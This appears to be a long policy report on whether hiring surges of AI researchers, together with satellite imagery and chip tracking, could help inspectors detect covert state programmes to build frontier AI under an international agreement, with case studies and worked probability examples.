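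Reflection AI had the clearest hiring surge of the six, growing from about 60 staff in autumn 2025 to about 230 roughly a year later. It has raised about $4.6 billion and rents computing power at SpaceX's Colossus II site for $150 million a month, about an eighth of what Anthropic pays SpaceX. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, on 16 October 2026. The model scored 30, while the fifth-place model scored 54.

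The other three companies are too young to judge, and they are trying something different from the leading laboratories:

- Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leading reinforcement learning at DeepMind, wants its systems to learn from experience instead of human data.
- AMI Labs is the company of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks that language models will not lead to human-level AI.
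- Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean started in August 2026 after 27 years at Google, aims to automate experiments in machine learning. It may use other companies' models for much of this work.

| Start-up | Started | People | Money raised | Compute | Released by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About 50 | About $8 billion | Reportedly Google's cloud at first; Nvidia deal for ten times more | Nothing |
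| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | About 30 at its introduction | Over $2 billion | Google's cloud; at least a gigawatt of Nvidia systems from early 2027 | Inkling and Inkling Small, at least 28 points behind fifth place |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About 230 | About $4.6 billion | $150 million a month, rented from SpaceX | Beam 1.0, 24 points behind fifth place |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | Unclear | $1.1 billion | A large Nvidia cluster in Google's cloud, announced in June 2026 | Nothing |
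| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Unclear | $1.03 billion | Unclear | Nothing |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Unclear | First round still open | Google's cloud | Nothing |

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects all six to need years. Its median dates for a frontier model run from April 2031 for SSI to June 2039 for AMI Labs. These forecasts are very rough. The range for SSI is November 2027 to July 2039, and in August 2026 FutureSearch's median for SSI was early 2029, about two years earlier than its current one.

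### What share of surges led to a competitive model?

Seven of the organisations discussed so far have either succeeded or had at least 24 months to try. xAI and Meta clearly succeeded. Mistral is a borderline success, and Anthropic took about 26 months, slightly too long. Microsoft, SSI and Reflection AI had no confirmed competitive model within two years. The success rate is therefore between two and four out of seven, or 29% to 57%, depending on whether Mistral and Anthropic are counted as successes.

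Some of these classifications could easily change. SSI may not belong on the list, since it hired so few people. Reflection had existed for more than 24 months when it released Beam, but most of its staff had arrived in the previous year, so one could reasonably give it until late 2027. The list omits ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi because it is unclear whether any of them had a surge.

Seven cases are too few to estimate the general success rate well, even if all are classified correctly. If they were a random sample with three successes, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 10% to 82%. They are not a random sample, because the earlier examples lean towards successes and FutureSearch picked its six because they had a lot of money. A group that left a laboratory, raised $50 million and quietly gave up would appear in neither set.

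The four start-ups left out of the count still have time to produce a competitive model, although Thinking Machines' 24 months end in February 2027. If all four failed, the share would fall to between 18% and 36%. A reasonable estimate is that between a fifth and a half of prominent hiring surges lead to a competitive model within about two years. The share among all surges, including forgotten ones, is probably lower.

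Compute explains part of the difference. xAI and Meta had very large clusters when they caught up, whereas Microsoft's new team had relatively few chips at first, and SSI and Thinking Machines are still waiting for most of theirs. Anthropic and Mistral managed with less compute, but frontier models needed far fewer chips at the time. A surge at an organisation with a very large cluster therefore seems a much better predictor of a competitive model than a surge alone.

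For an inspector, however, a hiring surge before an unsuccessful project may still be a correct warning, because an agreement would probably prohibit the attempt to build a frontier model, whether or not the model was any good. Under such rules, Reflection's hiring would have been a correct warning even though Beam scored only 30. A surge would be a false alarm if the organisation had hired the same people for permitted work, such as designing products or studying the safety of existing models.

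It is hard to estimate how often a hiring surge would be a false alarm, because reporters write about surges at companies that say they want to build powerful AI, and much less about an insurer or a hospital group that hires ten machine-learning engineers. Ordinary job changes add to the problem. Luke Metz's moves between laboratories, which Fried reported, would have counted as three arrivals in about two years, although they added no one to the supply of experienced people.

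### A worked example

The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose inspectors watch 200 organisations, one of which is running a prohibited project. Before they see any evidence, each organisation has a 1 in 200 chance, or 0.5%, of being the guilty one.

Now suppose that hiring surges occur in 80% of prohibited projects and at 10% of other organisations. Inspectors should expect an average of 19.9 surges among the 199 innocent organisations and 0.8 from the guilty one. If they pick an organisation with a surge at random, the chance that it has the prohibited project is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 19.9), or about 4%.

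The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds that the organisation is guilty start at 1 to 199. A surge has an 80% chance of appearing if it is guilty and a 10% chance if it is innocent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. Seeing a surge therefore raises the odds to 8 to 199, again a probability of about 4%, so the organisation is still very likely innocent.

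Inspectors then find a sign of undeclared chips at the same organisation, such as a power supply far too large for the hardware it has declared. Suppose such a sign appears in 60% of prohibited projects and 2% of other cases. Its likelihood ratio is 30, which raises the odds of a prohibited project to 240 to 199, a probability of about 55%.

| What inspectors see | Guilty organisations expected | Innocent organisations expected | Chance that one of them is guilty |
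|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| A hiring surge | 0.8 | 19.9 | 4% |
| A sign of undeclared chips | 0.6 | 4.0 | 13% |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.40 | 55% |

A 4% suspicion would justify some simple checks, such as reading the organisation's job advertisements or asking it for an explanation. It would hardly justify 20 surprise visits, the most a state would have to accept in a year under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. At 55%, a visit would be well justified, but a public accusation would still be reckless.

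The guilty organisation shows both signs less than half the time (80% × 60% = 48%), so a rule that required both before anyone investigated would miss the project slightly more often than it caught it. The absence of a surge is also only mildly reassuring, because the probability of guilt was already low and falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%.

The 80% may be too high, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies built strong models without a known surge. Using 40% instead lowers the final figure from 55% to 38%. The 10% also has to refer to a fixed period. If a tenth of innocent organisations have a surge each year, about 41% of them will have at least one in five years, and if organisations stayed under suspicion indefinitely, a large part of the industry would eventually be suspected.

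Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if, among innocent organisations, those with a surge are no more likely than the rest to show signs of undeclared chips. That is questionable, because fast-growing companies tend to hire people and buy hardware at the same time, and some will declare the hardware late. If 10% of innocent organisations with a surge showed signs of undeclared chips, instead of 2%, the final figure would be only 19%.

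Hiring evidence is least useful when a programme reassigns people who already work for the state. Surges could then be equally common among guilty and innocent organisations, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a surge would leave the probability of guilt at 0.5%. Inspectors would have to rely on evidence about chips, which alone would raise the probability to 13%.

### How a ban would change the odds

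The example's 10% is based on conditions roughly like today's, in which frontier research is legal and companies compete for researchers. Under a ban, much of that hiring would stop. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because researchers and companies would face possible prison sentences and social stigma, and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is.

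If innocent surges fell in the same proportion, 0.1% to 1% of innocent organisations would have one, instead of 10%. A surge alone would then be a good reason to investigate, because in the worked example it would raise the probability of a prohibited project to between 29% and 80%, compared with 4% before the ban.

This is probably too optimistic, because a ban would also change how potential violators behave. The threat of punishment should deter some prohibited projects, which would lower the base rate. If only one organisation in 1,000 had such a project, the same surge would imply a probability of between 7% and 44% that the organisation hiring had one. Violators would also take more care to hide their recruitment, so inspectors might notice far fewer than 80% of the surges that occurred.

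Scher's guess is also about research effort, and hiring might not fall as far. Under the agreement he has in mind, companies such as OpenAI could keep serving their existing models, so they would still need engineers. Other employers would want the same people for permitted work in medicine, robotics or computer security. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the recruits were doing, which is much harder to learn from public records than where they work.

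Hiring data would be most confusing just after the ban began. Thousands of researchers would have to find other work within a few months, and many would leave together for the same new employers. Innocent surges could therefore become more common at first, and rare only later. This would be a good time for a government to assemble a secret team. Inspectors could record where the key people worked before the agreement took effect and follow up on those whose next job was unclear, but they would still have many cases to sort through.

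### What satellites and chip records can find

Physical evidence has a better track record, at least for large sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, studied how well various methods of enforcing an AI agreement would work as the amount of hardware needed for a violation shrank. They conclude that under very strict limits, inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones, but searches for hidden chips would fail.

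Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Their cooling equipment reveals them. The hardware fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Such equipment beside a small building is suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings with a floor area of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

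A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 can fit all its hardware into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Even the sharper pictures taken by aircraft and drones would show nothing distinctive.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In the test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The largest of those four used only 3.2 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than public research, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection if a state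 actively concealed it, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

Electricity records likewise become less useful for smaller sites. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to examine them all eventually. Estimates for those above 0.1 megawatts range from 10,000 to 30,000, counting only buildings that their owners describe as data centres. A hidden site with 100 H100-equivalents would use about as much power as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

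Another approach is to start with the chips and trace where they went. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. This share understates how well chips can be located, because Epoch AI searched only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them.

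That leaves 4.5 million chips. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because xAI began Colossus with 100,000 chips, about a tenth of that number. But the untraced chips are probably scattered among many owners, and anyone who wanted to use them for a single large project would have to gather them in one place or link distant sites.

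Tracking should work much better for chips not yet made. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. With the cooperation of these companies and their governments, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. It would be harder to find chips that a state had set aside before it signed the agreement.

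### When hiring evidence adds something

Hiring evidence would add little to a search for another data centre like xAI's Colossus. A project with 100,000 chips needs a huge building, a large power supply and many contractors, and any of these would normally attract more attention than its hiring of researchers. xAI's recruitment became public 15 months before its data centre did, but that was because Musk was recruiting openly. Under an agreement, inspectors looking for a very large site would do better to focus on satellite images and chip records.

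For small sites, a hiring surge could be stronger evidence than a sign of undeclared chips. Suppose that the prohibited project in the worked example has only a few hundred chips, which lowers the chance of such a sign from 60% to 10%, while innocent organisations still show one 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio of the chip evidence then drops from 30 to 5, below the 8 for a hiring surge. Even together, the two would raise the probability of a prohibited project to only 17%.

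Whether small sites matter depends on what an agreement prohibits. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a strict limit on training compute, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. A hidden site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would use about five megawatts, and satellites might miss it. By the same optimistic arithmetic used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, it could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a little over two days and 10<sup>25</sup> in about three and a half weeks, but would need more than six years for 10<sup>27</sup>. Under the strictest proposals, a site that satellites cannot reliably find could be used to commit a serious violation in less than a month.

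Research needs even less hardware. Developing about half of the innovations in Peter Barnett's analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which Scher cites, took no more than about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

A secret research project would not stay so small if its researchers wanted to use their discoveries in a frontier model, because they would have to test them on more chips, which is easier to detect. Hiring evidence would therefore be most valuable between the first recruits and the first large experiments. No one knows how long that period would last. For xAI, less than seven weeks passed between the first report of recruiting and the first report of chips, but a state that already had hidden chips could begin large experiments as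 soon as the researchers arrived.

If a state had set aside 20,000 chips before it signed the agreement, hiring might be the only new sign, because inspectors would have no further chip purchases to notice. If the state also lacked people with frontier experience, it would have to hire them after signing, while inspectors were watching.

Projects that use someone else's data centre also leave little physical evidence of their own. At least four of the six start-ups rent their computing or plan to, mostly from Google. A satellite image of Google's data centre would not reveal which customers were using it or why, though the cloud provider's records would. If the provider refused to share those records or was secretly helping the project, a group of experienced researchers at an organisation with no declared hardware would be a reason to ask whose chips they were using. Scher suggests that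 governments could also look for both hiring and chip rentals in financial records. These are harder to leave blank than LinkedIn profiles, though they are also harder to obtain.

Most published proposals pay little attention to hiring data. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance but only two, both with Scher as lead author, include monitoring researchers' employment. This is understandable, because hiring data would produce so many false alarms today. Employment records would be most useful for deciding which of many possible sites to examine first. If inspectors could visit only 20 of 1,000 ordinary-looking buildings, they would sensibly start with any that belonged to an organisation that several former frontier researchers had recently joined.

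All of this assumes that a secret project needs researchers. Once AI systems can do this work themselves, as Scher expects, a state with such a system and a few hundred hidden chips could continue the research without recruiting anyone.

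## Would a state programme need a hiring surge?

A government with a frontier laboratory on its territory could probably staff a secret programme without a hiring surge, because the experts it needs already work there. Other governments would have to recruit abroad, spend years training their own people, or settle for a weaker model.

Even a government with its own laboratory would probably have to move some people off their usual work. But a score that counts arrivals at an employer would not rise if those people stayed on the same payroll.

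### Where the staff could come from

Judging from AI companies, a state programme with plenty of chips might need a core of between a dozen and fifty experienced people, plus perhaps a few hundred engineers and other staff. xAI began with a dozen people, Meta hired about fifty, and DeepSeek's seven main papers have 31 authors in common. None of these companies had to hide, so this estimate is only a guess.

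| Source of staff | Who changes employer | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic laboratory that the state takes over or directs | Possibly nobody, except people who refuse or fail vetting | New owners or contracts, dismissals, tighter security, fewer papers |
| Staff on loan from a domestic laboratory | Nobody on paper, though dozens or hundreds change workplace | Unexplained absences, slower work on public products |
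| Universities and defence institutes | Few people | Joint appointments, new institutes, researchers who publish less |
| New graduates | Nobody, since this is their first job | Scholarships and campus recruiting |
| Foreign laboratories | Nearly everyone | Resignations, visas, house moves, press reports |

Only recruitment from foreign laboratories closely resembles what xAI did. A takeover would be much harder to keep quiet than a contract, because a large company's investors, customers and employees would notice a change of owner. Under a contract, a government could pay a laboratory to work on something different, and the researchers' professional profiles would stay accurate.

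Staff loans can also leave little trace in hiring data. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. They kept their civilian jobs, so an analyst counting job changes would have recorded none. The Army announced these appointments, but a government could make similar arrangements in secret.

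Many capable people already work for the state in universities and defence institutes. Most of them have never trained a model on tens of thousands of chips, so they would have to learn by experiment what a recruit from an established laboratory already knows. Graduates would need even longer. DeepSeek succeeded with recent graduates, but it had plenty of chips for them to practise on and did not have to hide the work from inspectors. If a state started training people years before an agreement, a watch list of former laboratory staff would not include its team.

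### China and the United States

In China, company staff and state staff already overlapped before the current generation of models. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described about 30 Chinese organisations working towards broadly capable AI and called state involvement in the field "ubiquitous". Baidu, for example, built a language model with 260 billion parameters with Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed institute in Shenzhen. A Baidu vice-president, Wu Tian, was also deputy director of a national engineering laboratory that Baidu led. Someone with both a company post and a state post can move between the two kinds of work without any change in their employment records.

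A later project in Wuhan combined even more employers. CSET reports that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans in 2021 for a platform to develop "autonomously controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The following year, a second group of researchers from Beijing set up a Peking University institute in the same zone. These public projects are better evidence of how easily China can combine its experts than of what the experts achieved.

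To follow such work, Hannas and colleagues built a prototype "watchboard", a database of the people, institutions and research involved. It suits China better than a count of job changes, because it could show that a company's researchers also work at a state institute. They admitted that they might still have missed an important development "happening in a provincial lab or hiding in plain sight".

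The Chinese government can also increase its control over researchers without hiring them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A sudden travel ban on one laboratory's staff would be worth an inspector's attention, but a general ban is weak evidence of any particular project, since the government might only fear losing people or secrets.

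American laboratories are more independent of their government, which would need their consent or new legal powers. Most published discussion of a US national project is about a large and fairly open one. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* describes a project with 27 million H100-equivalents, which would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the average power use of New York City. A project of that size would be noticeable without employment records. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) likewise examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. A covert programme would be much smaller, but this literature is still useful for its discussion of staff.

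### Would vetting and relocation give the programme away?

A state might not need a hiring surge. The United States and China each have thousands of people who work on frontier models, and a secret programme might need fifty of them. Those fifty could stay on their employers' payrolls and keep their job titles, and their colleagues are used to teams that don't discuss their work.

One reply is that a secret programme could not use most of these people as they are. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, which considers whether the US government should nationalise the laboratories or put them on contract, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told them that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals. This was one person's impression. AI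 Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly 50% of top researchers come originally from China, but that estimate is based on where they took their first degree and includes people who never left China.

Neither figure shows how many researchers lack US citizenship, which matters because non-citizens cannot normally get a security clearance. Limited Access Authorization lets some of them see classified material, but only up to the Secret level. Harris and Harris want to expand it so that a national project could use foreign researchers. For citizens, the standard check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers, and may include interviews with friends and family, who would then know that something was happening.

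How much this would reveal depends on whether the government wants a whole laboratory or a small team. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 300 are not citizens. If the government took over the laboratory and excluded every non-citizen, 300 experienced people would be looking for work at about the same time. Harris and Harris propose an executive order that would let laboratories dismiss staff on the basis of background checks. Outsiders would see a wave of departures from the laboratory, followed by hiring surges at companies that took these people on but had no part in the programme.

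If the government wanted only 50 people, it could choose them from the 400 who were born in the United States, and nobody would have to be dismissed. Vetting would slow a small programme but would hardly expose it. Vetting would be even less of an obstacle in China, because Chinese laboratories employ mostly Chinese citizens.

Relocation is harder on the staff. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, replied that few of them would have to move. Most work at a laboratory does not require direct access to the weights of its best model, so even under the strictest of RAND's five security levels, only small groups would have to work in isolation.

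Nevo's reply is convincing for a project whose existence is public, where security is mainly meant to protect the model. A programme that breaks an agreement also has to hide what it is doing, and anyone who understands the work could report it, even without access to the weights. Its managers would have to move more of the staff inside the secure area or divide the work so that most of them don't know its purpose. Dividing the work would probably slow research, since people who don't know the goal can't easily notice when an approach is failing.

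An agreement would itself create a reason to move people, because inspections would make it risky to do forbidden work at a declared laboratory. A government that moved the work to an undeclared site would have to move the researchers too, or at least give them remote access. Colleagues would easily notice fifty absences among 1,000 staff, and so would inspectors with a list of names. Outsiders relying on LinkedIn would not, because the researchers' profiles would still name the old employer.

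The reply is therefore right that a state programme would take people away from their posts, but this wouldn't serve as a public warning, because someone with access to the laboratory would have to notice the absences. A government that expected an agreement could also transfer people a year or two before signing, when nobody had a reason to compare staff lists.

### States that would have to catch up

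Falcon is a well-documented case of a state trying to build a leading model without a frontier laboratory to draw on. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre that the government of Abu Dhabi set up in 2020, has released several generations of Falcon models. TII built its first large language model, Noor, with a small French company, LightOn. Noor was an Arabic model with 10 billion parameters, announced in April 2022. TII then released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September.

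The Falcon team's technical paper lists only 14 authors. At least five of them had worked on the project while employed by LightOn, according to an earlier paper on Falcon's training data, which also lists four people from TII. Mérouane Debbah, a senior TII researcher and another of the 14, had previously run a Huawei research centre in Paris. Neither LightOn nor Huawei was an established laboratory, so a watch list of people from OpenAI, DeepMind and similar places would have missed all six. The partnership with LightOn also let Abu Dhabi use experienced staff before any of them changed employer, so an analyst who counted arrivals at TII would have underestimated the team.

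To train Falcon 180B, TII used up to 4,096 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which it rented from Amazon. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so this was equal to roughly 1,300 H100s. The model learned from 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and each token:

6 × (180 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

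That is close to the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and nearly four times the limit in the strictest proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. A small state-backed team with no known recruits from an established laboratory therefore openly trained a model that a strict agreement would prohibit, and it used too few chips for satellites to detect reliably.

Falcon 180B was a good model for its time but did not reach the frontier. Its developers called it one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Hugging Face, the website that hosted it, placed it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test, and GPT-4 was already six months old. Falcon 180B was perhaps as close to the frontier as Grok-1, which xAI released two months later after hiring a far better-known team, but neither was competitive.

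xAI then built Colossus, while TII turned to smaller models. The largest in its Falcon 3 series of December 2024 had just 10 billion parameters. Three of the LightOn researchers left in 2023 to found the company Adaptive ML. It isn't clear whether TII gave up on very large models because it lost these people or because it preferred models that are cheap to run. Either way, a state that relies on hired expertise can lose it quickly, and a covert programme could not let its specialists leave so freely.

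Switzerland did something similar with people who mostly already worked for public institutions. In September 2025 its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer, which took about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by the same rule of thumb. Apertus was well behind the best models of the time, but its developers had set limits that a secret programme would ignore, such as respecting website owners' requests not to use their text.

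These are only two cases, and neither project was secret, but they suggest that whether a state needs a hiring surge depends on what the agreement forbids. A state can break a limit of around 10<sup>24</sup> operations with academics, a contractor and a few thousand chips. No state without an established laboratory has yet come close to building a model at the frontier of late 2026, though, and the obvious way to try would be to hire people who have built frontier models before.

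Theft could replace some of the hiring. Harris and Harris report that laboratory researchers generally believe a single algorithmic idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes. A spy could pass on such an idea without anyone changing jobs. But stolen ideas would be most useful to a team that could already run large experiments, and they would not teach a new team how to recover when a training run goes wrong.

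### How many people would a programme still need?

These staffing estimates all come from projects in which people did most of the work, but that is changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how much work the company's research staff can hand over to AI agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

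The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models efficiently. A covert programme could therefore do without some of the people who monitor training runs, but its software engineers would be harder to replace. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development". The success rates may also overstate how much research AI can do overall, because researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and people tend to hand over what they expect an agent to manage.

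METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the effect on a whole company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to interview employees and examine internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI.

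If both central guesses are right, the help AI has added since the earlier period accounts for about 40% of Anthropic's current rate of progress, because the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase. The share would be about 18% with a speed-up of 1.3 times, and 53% with a speed-up of 3 times. People and computing hardware still account for a large part of the total, and some of the rest may come from AI that Anthropic was already using.

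METR's evidence has two weaknesses. The speed-up shrank to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, the direction of the trend is hard to doubt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models succeed half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

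Waiting for experiments to finish limits how much the help can speed up a laboratory, but a covert programme could use it to employ fewer people instead. Suppose a programme has 100 people's worth of expert work to do. In the earlier invented example, ten experienced people vanish from public records in a normal quarter. The scores below show how unusual the total would look if the programme's whole team vanished in one quarter on top of those ten.

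| Share of expert work that AI does | People the programme needs | Score for that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 31.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 15.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 5 | 1.6 |

The disappearances would still be obvious at 50%, but at 95% they would look like an ordinary quarter. Even ten disappearances might go unnoticed, because the usual allowance for group departures could halve the score to 1.6. Detection would be harder than these figures imply if the recruits left no public records or if their departures were spread over a year.

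Judging by the OpenAI and METR results, AI can now do perhaps a quarter to a half of the expert work at the laboratories that use it best. A programme starting today would probably still want dozens of experienced people. That could change within a year or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

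A covert programme would also need access to a capable model and enough chips to run it. If it used a foreign company's service, the company could see its questions. If it ran a model itself, its agents and experiments would have to share a limited number of chips. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000 a day. A state with its own frontier laboratory and a large hidden cluster could support this level of use far more easily than a state trying to catch up.

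Automation may make the remaining people more important. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so the company believes that knowing how it uses AI for research would help a rival. Someone who left with that knowledge could be more useful to a covert programme than a whole team was in 2023, and a single resignation would not show up as a hiring surge.

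### How much computing power could China hide?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, has modelled a covert programme. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to locate all existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both countries can inspect, and raise the permitted level of AI together. The group asked how much China could hold back if it cheated.

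It estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so the forecasters see a one-in-five chance that the true figure is outside it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the scenario, says that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the interval, so his figure is close to a worst case.

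Even a small percentage of the world's AI compute can be a lot of hardware. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1% to 1.4% would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even the lower figure is twice as many as xAI had when it first switched on Colossus. In one branch of the scenario, the secret programme has about 500,000.

Yet Alexander writes that the secret programme would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly. The forecasters attribute this mainly to compute, which they regard as a key driver of progress. In their scenario, the legal projects have a couple of hundred times as many chips as the secret one. The timing also depends on how many algorithmic discoveries the secret programme can pick up from others.

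The interval measures chips and accounts for researchers only indirectly. A "competent" diversion requires officials and engineers who can set up a large hidden site without exposing it. To explain why the programme would be slow, the forecasters cite its shortage of compute and its access to algorithms, but they do not mention a shortage of staff. Leaving out staff is reasonable for China, which has several strong laboratories, but it would be much less reasonable for a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which could own the same number of chips and have few people who knew how to use them.

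The plan would also reduce the need for recruits by requiring companies to publish their research. A hidden team could read about many of the ideas that it would otherwise have to hire someone to explain. The forecasters expect other advantages to spread less easily, including large collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, software tuned to particular hardware, and methods that work only at very large scale. Recruits with recent experience at an established laboratory would help a secret programme most in these areas.

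The timing further weakens the hiring evidence. Because the diversion begins a year before the agreement, the government could assign its staff that year, while companies were still competing for researchers and inspectors had no baseline. If the core team came from Chinese laboratories, the model would not require a hiring surge after the agreement took effect.

The forecasters say they differed in their intuitions about covert programmes and remain quite uncertain. If good researchers turned out to be scarce, a secret programme would take even longer than they expect. Automation would shorten it. They worry more about cheating if governments reach an agreement only after AI can do most of the programming, because AI running on a hidden cluster could then do much of the work that would otherwise need staff.

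By 2040, the governments in the scenario are confident that no covert programme exists, partly because they can monitor chips better and partly because they have reliable lie detectors. Lie detectors would work even on people who had never changed employer, but nobody has built one reliable enough for this. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest rewarding whistleblowers who reveal hidden data centres. This needs no new technology, but a programme that used AI for most of its research would employ fewer people who could come forward.

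## Could a state recruit AI researchers in secret? What earlier secret programmes show

It is much easier to keep a secret from the public than from a rival government. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, yet few Americans knew what it was for until the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. Soviet spies, however, learned of the British and American work on the bomb early on, and a Soviet physicist worked out from scientific journals that the Americans had a secret project. A covert AI programme might need only a few hundred people, which would make it easier to hide, but a rival government might still discover it.

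### Leaks from the Manhattan Project

The project's security officers spent much of the war dealing with careless talk. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* summarises a declassified volume of the official history, which lists more than 1,500 leaks of secret information to unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected spying. Officers took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules, usually by issuing a reprimand and a warning.

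That is a little over one leak for every 100 people employed at the peak. At the same rate, a team of 300 would produce three or four leaks in about two years. The comparison is crude because most Manhattan Project workers did not know what they were building and had little to give away, whereas AI researchers would understand their work. The 1,500 cases also include only the leaks that security officers discovered.

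Few of these leaks reached anyone who could use them. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the American South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium 235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and judged it harmless. The serious damage came from a few spies who knew what they were passing on. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test.

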